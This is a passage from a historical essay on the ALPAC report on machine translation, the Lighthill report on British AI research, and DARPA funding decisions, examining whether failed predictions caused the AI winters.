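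The raters first scored each translated sentence for intelligibility on a scale from 1 to 9. A sentence scored 9 read like ordinary text, and a 5 meant that the general idea was clear only after considerable study. Carroll then measured fidelity indirectly. After scoring a sentence, raters saw the original (the students saw a careful English version of it) and judged how much it added to what they had already understood. If it added a lot, the translation had left out or distorted a lot.

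The students gave the human translations average intelligibility scores of 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. A few machine-translated sentences scored higher than a few human-translated ones. The fidelity ratings followed almost the same pattern. The human translation that scored 8.21 had been dictated quickly, so a human translation did not have to be slow or polished to score higher than the machine translations.

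ALPAC also reported a study by the American Institutes for Research that tested readers on Air Force translations of Russian documents. With unedited machine translations of physics texts, they read 21% more slowly than with human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. After a person had edited the machine translations, the gaps shrank to 11% and 13%.

### The cost per reader

Poor output might still be worth having if it was cheap enough. ALPAC worked out the saving from unedited machine translation with a short formula:

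S = C_H − C_M − W × N × (T_M − T_H)

Here S is the saving per 1,000 words, C_H and C_M are the costs of human and machine translation, W is the reader's hourly cost to his employer, N is the number of readers, and T_H and T_M are the hours each reader needs for the human and machine versions. JPRS charged the equivalent of $21.60 per 1,000 Russian words, and raw machine output cost $7.63. A reader cost $10 an hour and needed 0.16 hours for the machine version instead of 0.08. The machine therefore saved $13.97 on translation but added 80 cents in reading time for each reader. Overall, it was 37 cents cheaper with 17 readers and 43 cents more expensive with 18. Hutchins and others give the break-even point as 20 readers.

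One agency routinely made 175 copies of most translations, and at that circulation machine translation fared much worse than human translation. But ALPAC assumed that someone read every copy in full, even though it worried in its own recommendations about translations "that are never read".

The reading times are also doubtful. ALPAC took from Carroll's experiment the finding that machine output takes twice as long to read, but his raters had timed themselves both reading and scoring each sentence. If the 21% slowdown from the other study is closer to the truth, the threshold rises to 65 readers or more. The calculation also mixes units, with costs per 1,000 Russian words and reading times per 1,000 English words, although 1,000 Russian words become about 1,350 English ones. Correcting only the units lowers the threshold to about 12 readers, and making both changes puts it at roughly 50 to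 60. The famous number therefore changes a lot with these corrections, but on any of these figures a document with 175 real readers should have gone to a human translator.

### Machine output with human editing

The Air Force's Foreign Technology Division in Ohio used a computer to translate about 100,000 Russian words a day and employed people to correct the results. The average document took 109 days, or 44 if it had high priority. Outside contractors usually took 65 days plus 1.3 days for every 1,000 words, or about 75 days for a document of average length. The computer translated more than 7,500 words an hour, but documents waited in queues for editors and for the staff who assembled the final pages. Editing and page assembly accounted for over 70% of the cost.

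The edited machine translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $40 for the division's own translators and $33 for contractors. ALPAC wrote that JPRS could do the same work for less than half the price. This comparison again mixes prices per Russian word with prices per English word, and by the committee's own conversion, the JPRS price was 60% of the machine translation price. Hutchins's 2005 history still reports that ALPAC found machine translation twice as expensive as human translation.

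ALPAC also called the JPRS translations superior, but on weaker evidence. It asked seven editors to rank five documents from each service. The JPRS documents scored higher overall, but a statistical test could not rule out chance with any confidence. One of the five Air Force documents was an unedited draft by a human translator, and almost every editor ranked it last.

To compare editing with translation, ALPAC had 23 translators translate one passage from a Russian book and correct a machine translation of another. Eight found editing harder than translating, eight found it easier, six found it about the same, and one placed it between "easier" and "the same". The average speed was 8.7 words a minute for both tasks, but the four fastest translators produced 34% less when editing, while the four slowest produced 37% more.

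Hutchins complains that ALPAC emphasised the negative side of this divided result. In its main text, the committee quoted at length a physics writer who spent as much time editing as he would have spent translating, but also mentioned that the Air Force's own staff edited faster than they translated.

The committee then estimated what it would cost to supply 50 analysts with 11 million words of Russian a year:

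| Source | Estimated annual cost | ALPAC's rating of quality |
|---|---|---|
| Translators on the staff | $440,000 | Good |
| Outside contractors | $350,000 | Fair to good |
| JPRS | $240,000 | Fair |
| Machine translation, unedited | Over $80,000 | Unsatisfactory |
| Machine translation, edited | $400,000 | Fair |
| Human translators with computer-made glossaries | $310,000 | Excellent |
| Analysts who read Russian themselves | None for translation | Not rated |

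ALPAC liked the glossaries best. At a West German military agency, a translator underlined the English technical terms he wanted help with, and a computer printed their German equivalents in the order they occurred. In two small tests there, translators without such a list took 66% longer on average.

### "No immediate or predictable prospect"

ALPAC's case was therefore mainly economic. The committee wrote that only "a compelling economic argument" could justify giving people unedited machine output, and that its attitude might have been different if machine translation had been urgently needed. If translators had been scarce, the same scores from Carroll's raters could have supported a recommendation to spend more.

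ALPAC's chapter on the state of the technology confirms that the report's best-known sentence was a claim about timing. The committee wrote that nobody could rule out machine translation arriving suddenly, or at least quickly, but considered this very unlikely.

The committee then printed a letter from Victor Yngve, who led the work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Yngve agreed that the output was useless without editing and probably uneconomical with it, but he was "convinced that we will some day reach the point" where fully automatic translation would be feasible and economical. He said the necessary basic knowledge was missing and it was "anybody's guess" how soon anyone would obtain it. ALPAC agreed that it was wise to press on "in the name of science", but not because it foresaw any improvement in practical translation. In his summary of the letter, Hutchins quotes only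 Yngve's complaint about editing and omits his confidence in the eventual result.

The chapter does not mention Dostert's missed deadline, but the committee did discuss his demonstration, in a comparison that the committee's critics still resent.

### The comparison with 1954

ALPAC printed extracts from four recent machine translations of a Russian article on space biology, all of them hard to read. In one, guinea pigs became "the maritime piglets", and in another the cells of different tissues became "cages of different fabrics". The committee then listed some sentences from the 1954 demonstration, such as "TNT is produced from coal", and observed that they were more readable than the later translations.

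ALPAC's comparison of the 1954 program with four later systems could easily lead a reader to conclude that ten years of research had made machine translation worse. Hutchins calls the comparison perhaps a major flaw in ALPAC's method. The 1954 program could handle only the small set of sentences it was built for. The later systems had to translate an ordinary article that nobody had prepared for them, without additions to their dictionaries. ALPAC also did not mention that two of the four were still experimental prototypes.

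The committee did tell its readers that the 1954 text was "simple, or selected", and it called such early results "deceptively encouraging". The comparison is worthless as evidence about progress, but it is good evidence that the demonstration had misled people. Pierce later made the same point about the kind of model on which Dostert had based his forecast, writing in a statement for the NSF that work with "miniature models of language" had proved seriously deceptive.

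### What happened to the funding

ALPAC put government spending on machine translation and closely related subjects at about $20 million over ten years. Hutchins thinks American research on machine translation received only $12 million to $13 million. ALPAC's total includes $59,000 for the committee itself, $101,250 for a group in Cambridge, England, and almost $1.4 million for work at the University of Pennsylvania that people did not consider directly related even at the time. Hutchins also suspects that up to two thirds of the Air Force's $9.6 million went to computer equipment.

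Some funding had ended before the committee reported. In ALPAC's list of grants, Air Force spending falls from $1.5 million in 1959 to $561,000 in 1962, then rises sharply to about $2 million in 1964, the year the Ohio system became fully operational. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962, and Harvard's in 1964. Georgetown, whose system ALPAC singled out for criticism, had received no funding since 1963.

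Other projects survived the report. Wayne State University's continued until 1972 and the University of Texas's until 1975. In Science, Nelson (1967) named Texas, Georgetown and the CIA among the few American institutions that still had projects, and added that "the bloom is now off the rose". Research also went on in Canada, France and Germany.

The agencies sponsoring machine translation were already concerned about its lack of progress before the ALPAC report, which gave them a detailed justification for leaving. Missed expectations probably mattered most at this earlier stage, because they helped create the doubts that led the agencies to ask for advice. After that, the low price of human translators was the main reason support ended.

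The committee had not recommended that the government abandon research on computers and language. Pierce proposed that the NSF spend $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, more than the average of about $2 million a year that ALPAC had counted for machine translation. Harvey Brooks, a senior Academy colleague, passed this on in July 1966 because of a fear that people who read only the report might cut off funding for linguistics too. Language Log's *These can be aptly compared with the challenges, problems, and insights*, a linguist's post titled after ALPAC's praise for computational linguistics, says that people mainly remember the report as a negative assessment of machine translation.

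The damage to the field's reputation outlasted most of the projects. Hutchins's remark that an interest in the subject became "almost shameful" is one historian's judgment, made thirty years later, and no survey supports it. But other evidence is consistent with it. James Lighthill cited the committee's findings in his own attack on AI research. Later, in 1984, the year of McDermott's panel on an AI winter, Margaret King introduced a conference panel titled *When is the next ALPAC report due?*

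### How machine translation succeeded

ALPAC included unflattering extracts from four systems, one of which came from a small company that Peter Toma had set up after leaving Georgetown. Its translation turned mice into "meeth" and left dozens of Russian words untranslated. Hutchins says this system was presumably the forerunner of Systran, which the US Air Force installed in 1970, four years after the report. The European Commission followed in 1976. That same year, a Canadian system called Meteo began to translate weather reports, which have a small vocabulary and predictable sentences.

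ALPAC had considered only American officials' and scientists' need for translations from Russian. Hutchins writes that from the mid-1970s, administration and trade in Europe, Canada and Japan created more demand for translation than the traditional services could meet. The committee's economic argument may have been sound for the United States in 1966, but it depended on a surplus of translators that did not exist everywhere.

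These systems still used hand-written rules. Around 1990 a group at IBM published experiments with a system called Candide, which used statistics alone. It estimated from a large collection of texts and their human translations which words and phrases were likely to correspond. Japanese groups began translating by reusing stored examples. Neither approach needed rules of grammar or meaning. Statistical and example-based methods went on to dominate the research, as Hutchins describes in his later history. Bar-Hillel's 1960 survey had included a section against the "overestimation of statistics".

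Neural networks replaced the statistical systems in the 2010s. Like those systems, they learn from existing translations, but the large language models that many people now use for translation learn mostly from ordinary text. How close both kinds of system come to a good professional translator still depends on the languages and the kind of writing.

Machine translation was useful without an editor well before these models. Some readers in the 1960s were already content with crude, unrevised output because they got it quickly. By the late 1990s people were using free online services to read foreign web pages, where speed mattered more than quality. If that counts as the achievement Dostert had in mind, he was right that machine translation was possible, but his prediction was about forty years too early and his hundred hand-written rules contributed little to it.

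ALPAC's forecast was more accurate, since nobody produced useful automatic translation of general text for a wide public in the following decades. Bar-Hillel was right that a translator has to know about toy boxes and playpens. But today's language models usually identify the correct meaning of "pen" in his story without anyone having written an encyclopedia for them.

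## What did the Lighthill report say about failed predictions?

ALPAC judged machine translation mainly on its cost. The next official criticism of AI research came seven years later from the British mathematician Sir James Lighthill, who openly used failed predictions as evidence.

Lighthill was Lucasian Professor of Applied Mathematics at Cambridge, an authority on fluid dynamics with no background in AI. Brian Flowers, who chaired the Science Research Council (SRC), the main sponsor of British university science, asked him for an independent opinion of the field. The SRC was receiving more and more applications for AI funding, and the group at Edinburgh wanted a DEC-10, the American computer most US AI researchers used. Lighthill spent two months reading and consulting people, and finished in July 1972. The SRC published his survey the next year with replies from four scientists, in what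 people now call the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

### Automation, the nervous system and the "bridge"

Lighthill sorted AI research into categories A, B and C. Category A, advanced automation, covered machines meant to replace people at particular jobs, such as reading printed characters, recognising speech, translating or assembling products. Category C covered computer models of the central nervous system, which researchers could test against experiments in biology and psychology. Lighthill thought both had clear aims and had made "respectable" progress, though much less than people had hoped.

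The B in category B stood for both "building robots" and the "bridge" between categories A and C. Lighthill used "robot" to mean any device or program that imitates human abilities without doing a useful job, so chess programs counted, as did a program that conversed about toy blocks. The main justification he recognised for building robots was that they might supply ideas for automation or the study of the brain. He concluded that the attempt to build this bridge "is not succeeding".

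The founders' ambition to build a machine with general intelligence fell into category B, as did any research into how intelligence works in general, whether in brains or computers. Lighthill therefore directed his harshest criticism at the work closest to the founders' largest claim.

He may have taken the scheme from one of his main opponents, Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh. In a report to the SRC on computing in 1964, Michie had drawn the field as a dumbbell, with automation at one end, the nervous system at the other and a question mark on the bridge between them. The historian Jon Agar argues in *What is science for?* (2020) that the two pictures are so similar that Lighthill must have based his on Michie's, directly or indirectly.

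### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill said one general cause of the field's disappointments was that researchers had failed to recognise the implications of the "combinatorial explosion". The number of ways to combine things grows much faster than the number of things. Ten facts form 120 different groups of three, but a thousand form more than 166 million. A program that looks for useful connections by trying combinations soon has too many to try.

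The same thing happens when a program plans ahead. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex who wrote the longest of the four replies, expressed this as a formula. A program that has n choices at each step and looks r steps ahead has to consider n^r paths. With ten choices at each step, there are 100,000 five-step plans, 10 billion ten-step plans and 10^15 fifteen-step plans. A computer that checked a million plans a second would finish the five-step plans in a tenth of a second and the ten-step plans in under three hours, but would need about 32 years for the fifteen-step plans. Making the computer a thousand times faster would let it look only three steps further in the same time. This is why Lighthill thought that the explosion quickly cancelled out any gain in computer power.

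Rules of thumb reduce the problem. If a rule rejects eight of the ten choices at every step, only 32,768 fifteen-step plans remain. Lighthill said such heuristic methods were the only ones that worked. But the rules came from people who already knew the subject, which he considered "a serious setback to more extreme versions of the AI philosophy".

Lighthill's best example was DENDRAL, a program that works out the structure of a molecule from mass spectrometer measurements. It performed well because its designers had carefully studied how chemical structures relate to such measurements. Programs meant to solve any kind of problem performed badly. He concluded that AI succeeded only when programmers supplied a great deal of human knowledge about a narrow subject.

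Lighthill discussed one possible exception at length. Terry Winograd of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had written a program that took orders and answered questions in English about blocks on an imaginary table. Some researchers told Lighthill that the program had restored their optimism. He admired it, but noted that a large computer was barely powerful enough for a slow conversation about a tabletop. He expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent anyone from extending the same methods to a much wider range of subjects.

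### The letters of 1972

Lighthill wrote that people had entered the field around 1950, and even around 1960, with hopes that were "very far from having been realised in 1972". He added that the publicised predictions had gone further than most researchers themselves expected, and that the failure of those predictions had embarrassed these researchers.

Lighthill also considered whether it was fair to bring up old predictions. Some robot researchers admitted that their early ideas had been naive and said they now knew what was realistic. Lighthill granted that it might be better to judge these researchers by what they had achieved, but he went ahead with the comparison because "in some quarters wild predictions" were still being made.

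Lighthill's evidence was letters to him from "able and respected scientists". According to Lighthill, the writers thought an all-purpose intelligence with a human-scale store of knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machine intelligence might exceed human intelligence by 2000. In response to these 1972 predictions, he wrote that "one may be wise to compare the predictions of the past against performance".

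This argument from track record is that earlier forecasts like these failed, so a reader should be cautious about the new ones. It gives a reason to doubt the dates in the letters, but it has no bearing on whether such machines can exist.

Lighthill made the argument weakly. He did not name the letter writers or quote any old forecast with its date, so a member of the SRC could not check how bad the record was. He could have found examples. By 1972, Simon and Newell's deadline for a computer chess champion was five years past, and Simon's decade for duplicating the brain's problem-solving had also run out.

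Lighthill's conclusions depended very little on the letters. Without them, he could still have said that category B was failing, because he based that judgment on what programs could do in 1972 and on his view that the work had no sufficient purpose of its own. He relied much more on the combinatorial explosion, which was his main reason for expecting general programs to go on failing. A poor 25 years does not by itself show that the next 25 will be poor. The failed predictions mainly served to discredit the optimists who disagreed with him.

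On that point he was right. Nobody built an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s, and no machine exceeded human intelligence by 2000.

### Did Lighthill doubt the date or the possibility?

Most of what Lighthill wrote about the future concerns timing. His clearest forecast was that it was unrealistic to expect highly general learning systems with a large store of knowledge "in the 20th century". He presented this as the general conclusion of people who had studied the work. He thought the 1970s were "not the right decade" to start work on computers that teach by conversing with pupils. He called the general-purpose program "as remote as ever", which leaves open whether anyone would eventually write one.

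Lighthill also declined to consider anything later than 2000, because he thought speculation beyond that date was too uncertain to mention or to use in any decision about research. He therefore did not distinguish between a machine that would arrive in 2030 and one that would never arrive.

In a few places Lighthill came close to doubting that some goals were possible. He wrote that software might never be able to simulate the brain's ability to organise itself, however ingenious the programmers were, and that machine recognition of handwriting "appears completely out of reach". He also reported that some robot researchers saw "negligible hope" of approaching human hand-eye coordination. He qualified the first two claims with "may" or "appears" and attributed the third to other people, so he did not flatly state in any of these passages that something was impossible.

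The combinatorial explosion affects programs that try combinations without knowing which ones matter. It can't be a barrier to every possible kind of intelligence, because people learn an enormous number of facts and can still plan a journey. A reader could easily take the argument further than Lighthill did, because if faster computers hardly help, waiting for them hardly helps either, which seems to support "never" as much as "not before 2000". But to show that computers could never learn and plan as people do, Lighthill would have had to show that they could get the necessary knowledge only from human programmers, as Bar-Hillel had assumed about translation in 1960.

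### How his judgments turned out

| Subject | Lighthill's judgment in 1972 | Right or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Machines recognise only a very small vocabulary; learning from many speakers looks feasible only for sets of words as small as the ten digits | Right in 1972; wrong about learning by the late 1980s, and about ordinary speech by 1997, when people could buy software that took continuous dictation |
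| Handwriting | "Completely out of reach" | Wrong by the late 1990s, when machines were reading handwritten addresses and cheques |
| Translation | Poor prospects for a program versatile enough to be commercially valuable | Arguably wrong by 1976, when the European Commission adopted Systran; clearly wrong by the late 1990s, when people used free online services |
| Chess | The best programs play like county club players, and masters beat them easily | Right in 1972; out of date by 1983, when a program earned the title of master in the United States |
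| General programs | No highly general learning system with a large store of knowledge in the 20th century | Right; the large language models of the 2020s are the first strong candidates |

Lighthill was right about the hardest problem on the list and too pessimistic about three easier ones. He misjudged both speech and handwriting because he thought the combinatorial explosion ruled out learning from examples for all but the smallest vocabularies. Researchers solved both problems largely with programs that learned from thousands of recorded or written examples. A program that learns to read digits adjusts a set of numbers until its answers match the examples, so it never has to go through most of the possible arrangements of ink.

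Lighthill's survey was already a little out of date on translation. He wrote that no later development had undermined ALPAC's conclusion, but the US Air Force had installed the Systran translation system in 1970.

Lighthill was partly right about chess. He wrote that chess programs owed their modest success to the computer's speed in looking ahead and to a scoring function that people had built from their own knowledge of the game, which is also a fair description of Deep Blue. He was wrong to find this discouraging, since a faster computer and a better scoring function were enough for Deep Blue to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

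### The replies

Sutherland wanted the letter B to stand for "basic" research. In his reply to Lighthill, he argued that the work had its own aim, to find out what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour, and that most of the field's new ideas had come from it. Michie made a similar point with a comparison from Lighthill's own subject. He argued that the bridge between aircraft engineering and the study of bird flight is the theory of aerodynamics, not the building of wind tunnels, which are equipment for testing that theory. Michie thought that robots were test equipment for a theory of intelligence that was still primitive.

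John McCarthy, who had helped found the field at Dartmouth, agreed with them. In his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1974, he wrote that Lighthill's categories left no room for the field's main scientific activity, the study of problem-solving apart from its uses and from animals and people.

McCarthy also rejected one of Lighthill's favourite comparisons. Lighthill had praised an automatic landing system that used conventional engineering and had satisfied the British authorities that it would fail less than once in ten million landings. McCarthy pointed out that such a system relies on radio signals and a clear, straight runway. An aircraft would need AI to land on an unmarked dirt strip that might have cows or potholes on it.

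Sutherland and McCarthy both replied that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years and that rules of thumb existed to deal with it. This correction was fair, because Lighthill had written as though the field did not understand the problem. McCarthy conceded that some people were "briefly over-optimistic" about general methods for proving theorems. Sutherland called Lighthill's doubt about very large stores of knowledge "almost an act of faith", since nobody could yet know "how far (or how soon)" better rules would overcome the difficulty. He admitted that no solution was in sight to the problem of getting a program to create its own rules.

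#### What they said about the failed predictions

Sutherland called the failure of the wilder forecasts "irrelevant to assessing the actual merit of what has been achieved". He wrote that it would be remarkable if a handful of scientists had matched in 25 years what evolution took a million years to produce. This is a good defence of the research, but it doesn't answer Lighthill's point about the letters, because Lighthill was using the old forecasts to judge new ones. Neither Sutherland nor Michie defended the letter writers' dates, and Michie's reply does not mention the letters.

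McCarthy explained why some of the forecasts had failed. He wrote that people occasionally invent a general scheme that is supposed to handle any problem once the machine has the relevant knowledge. His examples included Simon and Newell's General Problem Solver and PLANNER, the programming language that Winograd's program depended on. In both cases, people had published predictions that computers would reach a certain level of performance by a certain time. The predictions might have come true if the schemes had been as good as their inventors believed.

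On this account, the forecasters got the date wrong because they were wrong about the method. Their failure discredits that method and the date that depended on it, but another method could still work. McCarthy expected that one probably would eventually, but he wished that the inventors of new methods would express their hopes "in a more guarded form".

McCarthy was less helpful about what should count as failure. He had bet £250 that chess programs would do better than the "experienced amateur" level by 1978, and said he would be disappointed, though not very surprised, if he lost. He lost when the chess player David Levy beat the best program of the day that year. But McCarthy saw no way to set a date by which researchers had to solve the remaining problems in chess "in order to avoid disappointment" in AI as a whole. A sponsor who accepts no deadline at all will find it hard to tell slow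 progress from a dead end, although a single arbitrary deadline would be a poor test of a whole field.

McCarthy also wrongly predicted how chess programs would improve. He thought that improving existing search methods would not be enough, and that master-level play probably had to wait until programmers could easily give the programs general patterns of pieces. Instead, programs reached master level mainly by searching faster and further.

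#### The other commentators

Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, basically agreed with Lighthill. He doubted that category B could be justified by its side effects, and thought "artificial intelligence" a "rather pernicious label" for a mixed collection of activities. But he warned that it would be disastrous to conclude that AI should get no support. He also defended machine translation, which he considered a technological failure but not intellectually negligible.

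Christopher Longuet-Higgins worked at Edinburgh but did not share Michie's view of AI. He thought it was valuable chiefly for what it could reveal about the human mind. Jon Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, places him "firmly on Lighthill's side". This is mostly right, but Longuet-Higgins also wrote that he sympathized with Sutherland's idea of basic AI, because the same general problems kept appearing in different studies of the mind.

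Michie complained about Lighthill's methods as well. The survey names about fifty people whose work or comments had helped Lighthill, including McCarthy, Minsky and other leading Americans. According to Michie, Lighthill had only read their publications and had not asked for their opinions. American researchers protested too. Nils Nilsson and ten others wrote to Flowers in May 1973. Their letter is one of several that Agar found in the archives.

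### The televised debate

In June 1973 Lighthill debated Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory at the Royal Institution in London, and the BBC filmed the debate. Edinburgh University's AI applications institute keeps a recording, listed as *BBC TV* (AIAI).

McCarthy's notes for the debate, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), survive in a computer file dated 22 June. He planned to say that making machines as intelligent as people might take a long time, and to ask, "Why should you say the field has failed after 25 years?" He also planned to defend chess as convenient for experiments, as fruit flies are for geneticists, by asking whether Lighthill would advocate "doing genetics on elephants".

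McCarthy went too far in another note, where he wrote that abandoning AI would mean deciding that it was "impossible or not worthwhile" to understand how intelligence works. A funding council could have other reasons, such as wanting to leave the research to richer countries. Lighthill himself had described Britain as a poorer country that could not afford to share out research money without enough scientific argument.

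McCarthy also listed "legitimate beefs" that the public could have with AI. He thought too many researchers were satisfied with making a computer do something new, and didn't design their experiments to learn how intelligence works.

Lighthill's three opponents had all met colleagues at Lake Como, Italy, in 1972 to discuss the social implications of machine intelligence. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) finds that they were actively predicting its risks. So Lighthill had some reason to think that large expectations were still common among leading researchers, although he didn't say which of them had written to him.

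### What lay behind the report

Lighthill described his survey as independent. Drawing on Lighthill's papers at University College London and other archives, Agar shows that the SRC gave the survey a "preliminary steer" before Lighthill wrote it. Bushell, who follows Agar, calls the steer strong and says it concerned what the SRC expected the report to find. He connects the steer with money, because Edinburgh and Sussex were both pressing for expensive American computers.

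The SRC's steer was one influence on Lighthill's attack on category B. Agar argues that another was a principle Lighthill held throughout his career, that the best research is closely tied to solving practical problems. Agar cites an obituary saying that in 1952 Lighthill delayed a pioneering paper on aerodynamic noise for sixteen months to rewrite it for aircraft engine designers. By that principle, category B was bound to do badly, because Lighthill had defined it as work with no useful purpose.

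Agar's findings make the failed predictions look less important. A sponsor worried about the price of computers and a mathematician who disliked research without an application could have reached much the same conclusion even if nobody had predicted a thinking machine. The principle that research should address a practical problem would also explain why Lighthill paid so little attention to what might be possible after 2000, since research that might become useful in fifty years has no such problem to solve today.

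This makes the report poor evidence that missed dates alone turned a neutral observer against AI. Lighthill still had grounds for his arguments, since the combinatorial explosion was real and general programs did perform badly in 1972.

### British funding after 1973

Lighthill made no costed recommendations, and the published version left out his comments on particular British groups. He forecast that AI would split apart over the next 25 years as its successful parts joined the subjects they served. Continued failure in category B might cause "progressive loss of prestige", and funding would ultimately fall. But he was writing for the SRC, which funded the British work and could make his forecast come true if it believed him. He knew that its decisions would affect the outcome.

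An introduction on the website that reproduces the symposium describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI that lasted almost a decade among the British academic establishment, including the SRC. Bushell writes that money for basic AI research dried up quickly. In the abstract of his talk *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence* (Bundy, 2019), Alan Bundy, who had arrived at Edinburgh as a young researcher in 1971, blames the report for a drastic reduction in funding across the world. Haigh's history gives good reason to doubt that claim.

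The effect in Britain is much better supported, although the evidence comes from recollections and staff numbers rather than budgets. Williams (2024) calls the years after the report "a lean time for AI in the UK", and finds that Edinburgh's Department of Artificial Intelligence had only four academic staff by 1979. Departures and internal disputes also contributed to this decline. Gregory had left Edinburgh in 1970, before Lighthill began, and the remaining leaders were quarrelling over administration and access to computers. In 1974 the university reorganised its AI work and put Michie in a separate unit, and Longuet-Higgins moved to Sussex.

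AI research received larger sums again in the 1980s. In September 1982 the SRC's successor, the Science and Engineering Research Council, held a review meeting on "intelligent knowledge-based systems", programs such as expert systems that rely on a store of knowledge about a subject. The council accepted the findings, which became part of the Alvey Programme, a national computing research programme that the government launched in 1983 in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project.

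Needham changed his emphasis too. In October 1982 he and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer, whom Lighthill had also consulted, recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. The next month, in a letter that Agar quotes, Lighthill defended his report by saying that the changes it led to had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish", which is hard to reconcile with a department of four.

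In 1986 Lighthill told an interviewer that AI had developed "very much as I forecast". He had a point, because the expert systems that attracted the new money relied on human knowledge about narrow subjects, as he had said successful programs would. The British government could pay for them without believing that a machine would exceed human intelligence by 2000.

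## Did broken promises cause the AI winters?

Lighthill's report mattered most in Britain, but most of the money for AI research came from the United States. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that in the 1960s ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. Most of this money went to MIT and Stanford. If AI had a winter in the 1970s, ARPA's spending should show it. In the 1980s companies had also invested heavily in AI, so more people lost money when the boom ended.

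### What changed at ARPA

*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that ARPA commissioned and later stopped funding, describes how little the agency asked of AI researchers in the 1960s. Allen Newell recalled that his group described its plans to the agency only "in sort of general terms" and then did what the group thought was right.

The agency became stricter in stages. Lawrence Roberts, who took over its computing office in 1969, made AI a formal programme with its own budget line, which he then had to justify to the Pentagon and Congress. In 1972 Congress added "Defense" to the agency's name, making it DARPA. George Heilmeier, who became its director in 1975, asked the same questions about every proposal, including what would count as success and what the milestones were. He thought AI researchers had wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon".

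Basic research lost the most funding. At the start of the 1970s, the computing office spent about 60% of its money on basic research and 40% on applied, and under Heilmeier it roughly reversed those proportions. He also held the office's total budget flat. DARPA's inflation-adjusted funding fell steadily from 1970 to 1976 and had not recovered by 1979.

None of these figures is for AI alone, so they don't show how much AI lost. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of government support for computing, finds that DARPA's AI funding to Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "diminish much", although the agency wanted more reports and more tangible results. The fourth large laboratory, at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), did worse. It had concentrated on robots such as Shakey, and DARPA moved money out of robotics.

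The council partly attributes that move to Lighthill's report, which led the Pentagon to set up its own panel on DARPA's AI programme. But it quotes Saul Amarel, who later ran DARPA's computing office, as saying that the report "didn't affect this country".

### The Mansfield Amendment

Congress had meanwhile restricted what kinds of research the Pentagon could pay for. Haigh dates this law to 1973, but the National Research Council correctly dates it to 1969. The restriction, called the Mansfield Amendment after Senator Mike Mansfield, is section 203 of the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-121* (1969), dated 19 November. It barred the Pentagon from spending money on any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". It applied only to funds that the same Act authorised for the 1970 fiscal year.

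The following year, Congress replaced the amendment with a weaker rule that lasted longer, though Roland and Shiman describe this as a repeal. Under *Public Law 91-441* (1970), a project needed only "a potential relationship" to a military function, and the Secretary of Defense decided whether it had one. The rule covered money authorised by "this or any other Act", so it did not expire with that year's budget. Congress added that the government should support more basic science, with a larger share of the money going through the civilian National Science Foundation.

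Almost any AI project could have met the 1970 standard if the Secretary of Defense was sympathetic. The law mattered mainly because the Pentagon had changed its procedures to comply with the stricter version and then kept them. Roberts recalled that the amendment "forced us to generate considerable paperwork", and that his office emphasised the possible impact of the research over the theory in its submissions to Congress about AI. The law made basic research harder to fund, and it also gave supporters of that research a reason to promise practical results.

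Mansfield was reacting to the Pentagon, not to anything AI researchers had said. He thought it was out of control, as its policies in Vietnam seemed to show, and that it should concentrate on its main business. The amendment helps explain why DARPA moved from basic to applied research in every field it supported. It doesn't explain why DARPA treated robots worse than other AI projects, or explain the timing of the supposed winter very well, since Congress passed it about five years before the winter began.

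Heilmeier's decisions explain more. According to Roland and Shiman, he often found AI programmes too unstructured and unfocused to deserve the agency's money. He objected that researchers had not committed themselves to anything he could check, which is close to the opposite of complaining about a broken promise. The failed forecasts of the 1960s may have made him and other officials less patient, but the reasons he gave were about the proposals he was reviewing.

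### The speech-understanding programme

DARPA's speech-understanding programme is a better test, because it had a deadline and a numerical target. Roberts started it in 1971, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee chaired by John Pierce, who had also chaired ALPAC. According to Roberts, Pierce said it would be impossible to make a computer understand human speech.

Roberts wanted a machine that could handle 10,000 English words spoken by anyone. His advisers, who included Newell and J. C. R. Licklider, recommended a much easier goal of 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people, on a restricted subject. The machine was to get the meaning wrong less than 10% of the time, and researchers had five years to build it. Roberts committed $3 million a year and intended to fund a second five-year project afterward.

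At the end of the five years, Carnegie Mellon demonstrated two systems, and the research company Bolt, Beranek and Newman demonstrated a third. Nobody tested a fourth, which SRI had developed with another company. Carnegie Mellon's Harpy performed best. It stored all the sentences it could accept, with the possible pronunciations of each word, as paths through one large network. As a person spoke, Harpy followed only the paths that best matched the sound so far, so it had fewer possibilities to consider. Its developers reported that it had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and misunderstood about 5% of sentences from five speakers.

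Harpy met the target on those figures, but Roland and Shiman write that Heilmeier drastically cut the money for speech research "when it failed to achieve its benchmarks". The National Research Council, in a fuller account, writes that Harpy came closest to the original goals and may have exceeded them. But nobody had worked out all the details of the tests at the start, so people could disagree about the result, and some DARPA managers thought the programme had failed. DARPA ended it without funding the second five years.

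Licklider later said that the project "met its main objectives, but that wasn't enough to save it". He had helped set those objectives, so he was not a neutral judge, but his explanation fits the evidence better than simple failure does. Harpy could understand only sentences that followed a small, fixed grammar, and an official who still had Roberts's original goal in mind would reasonably have been disappointed. But the researchers had promised the smaller system, and they probably delivered it.

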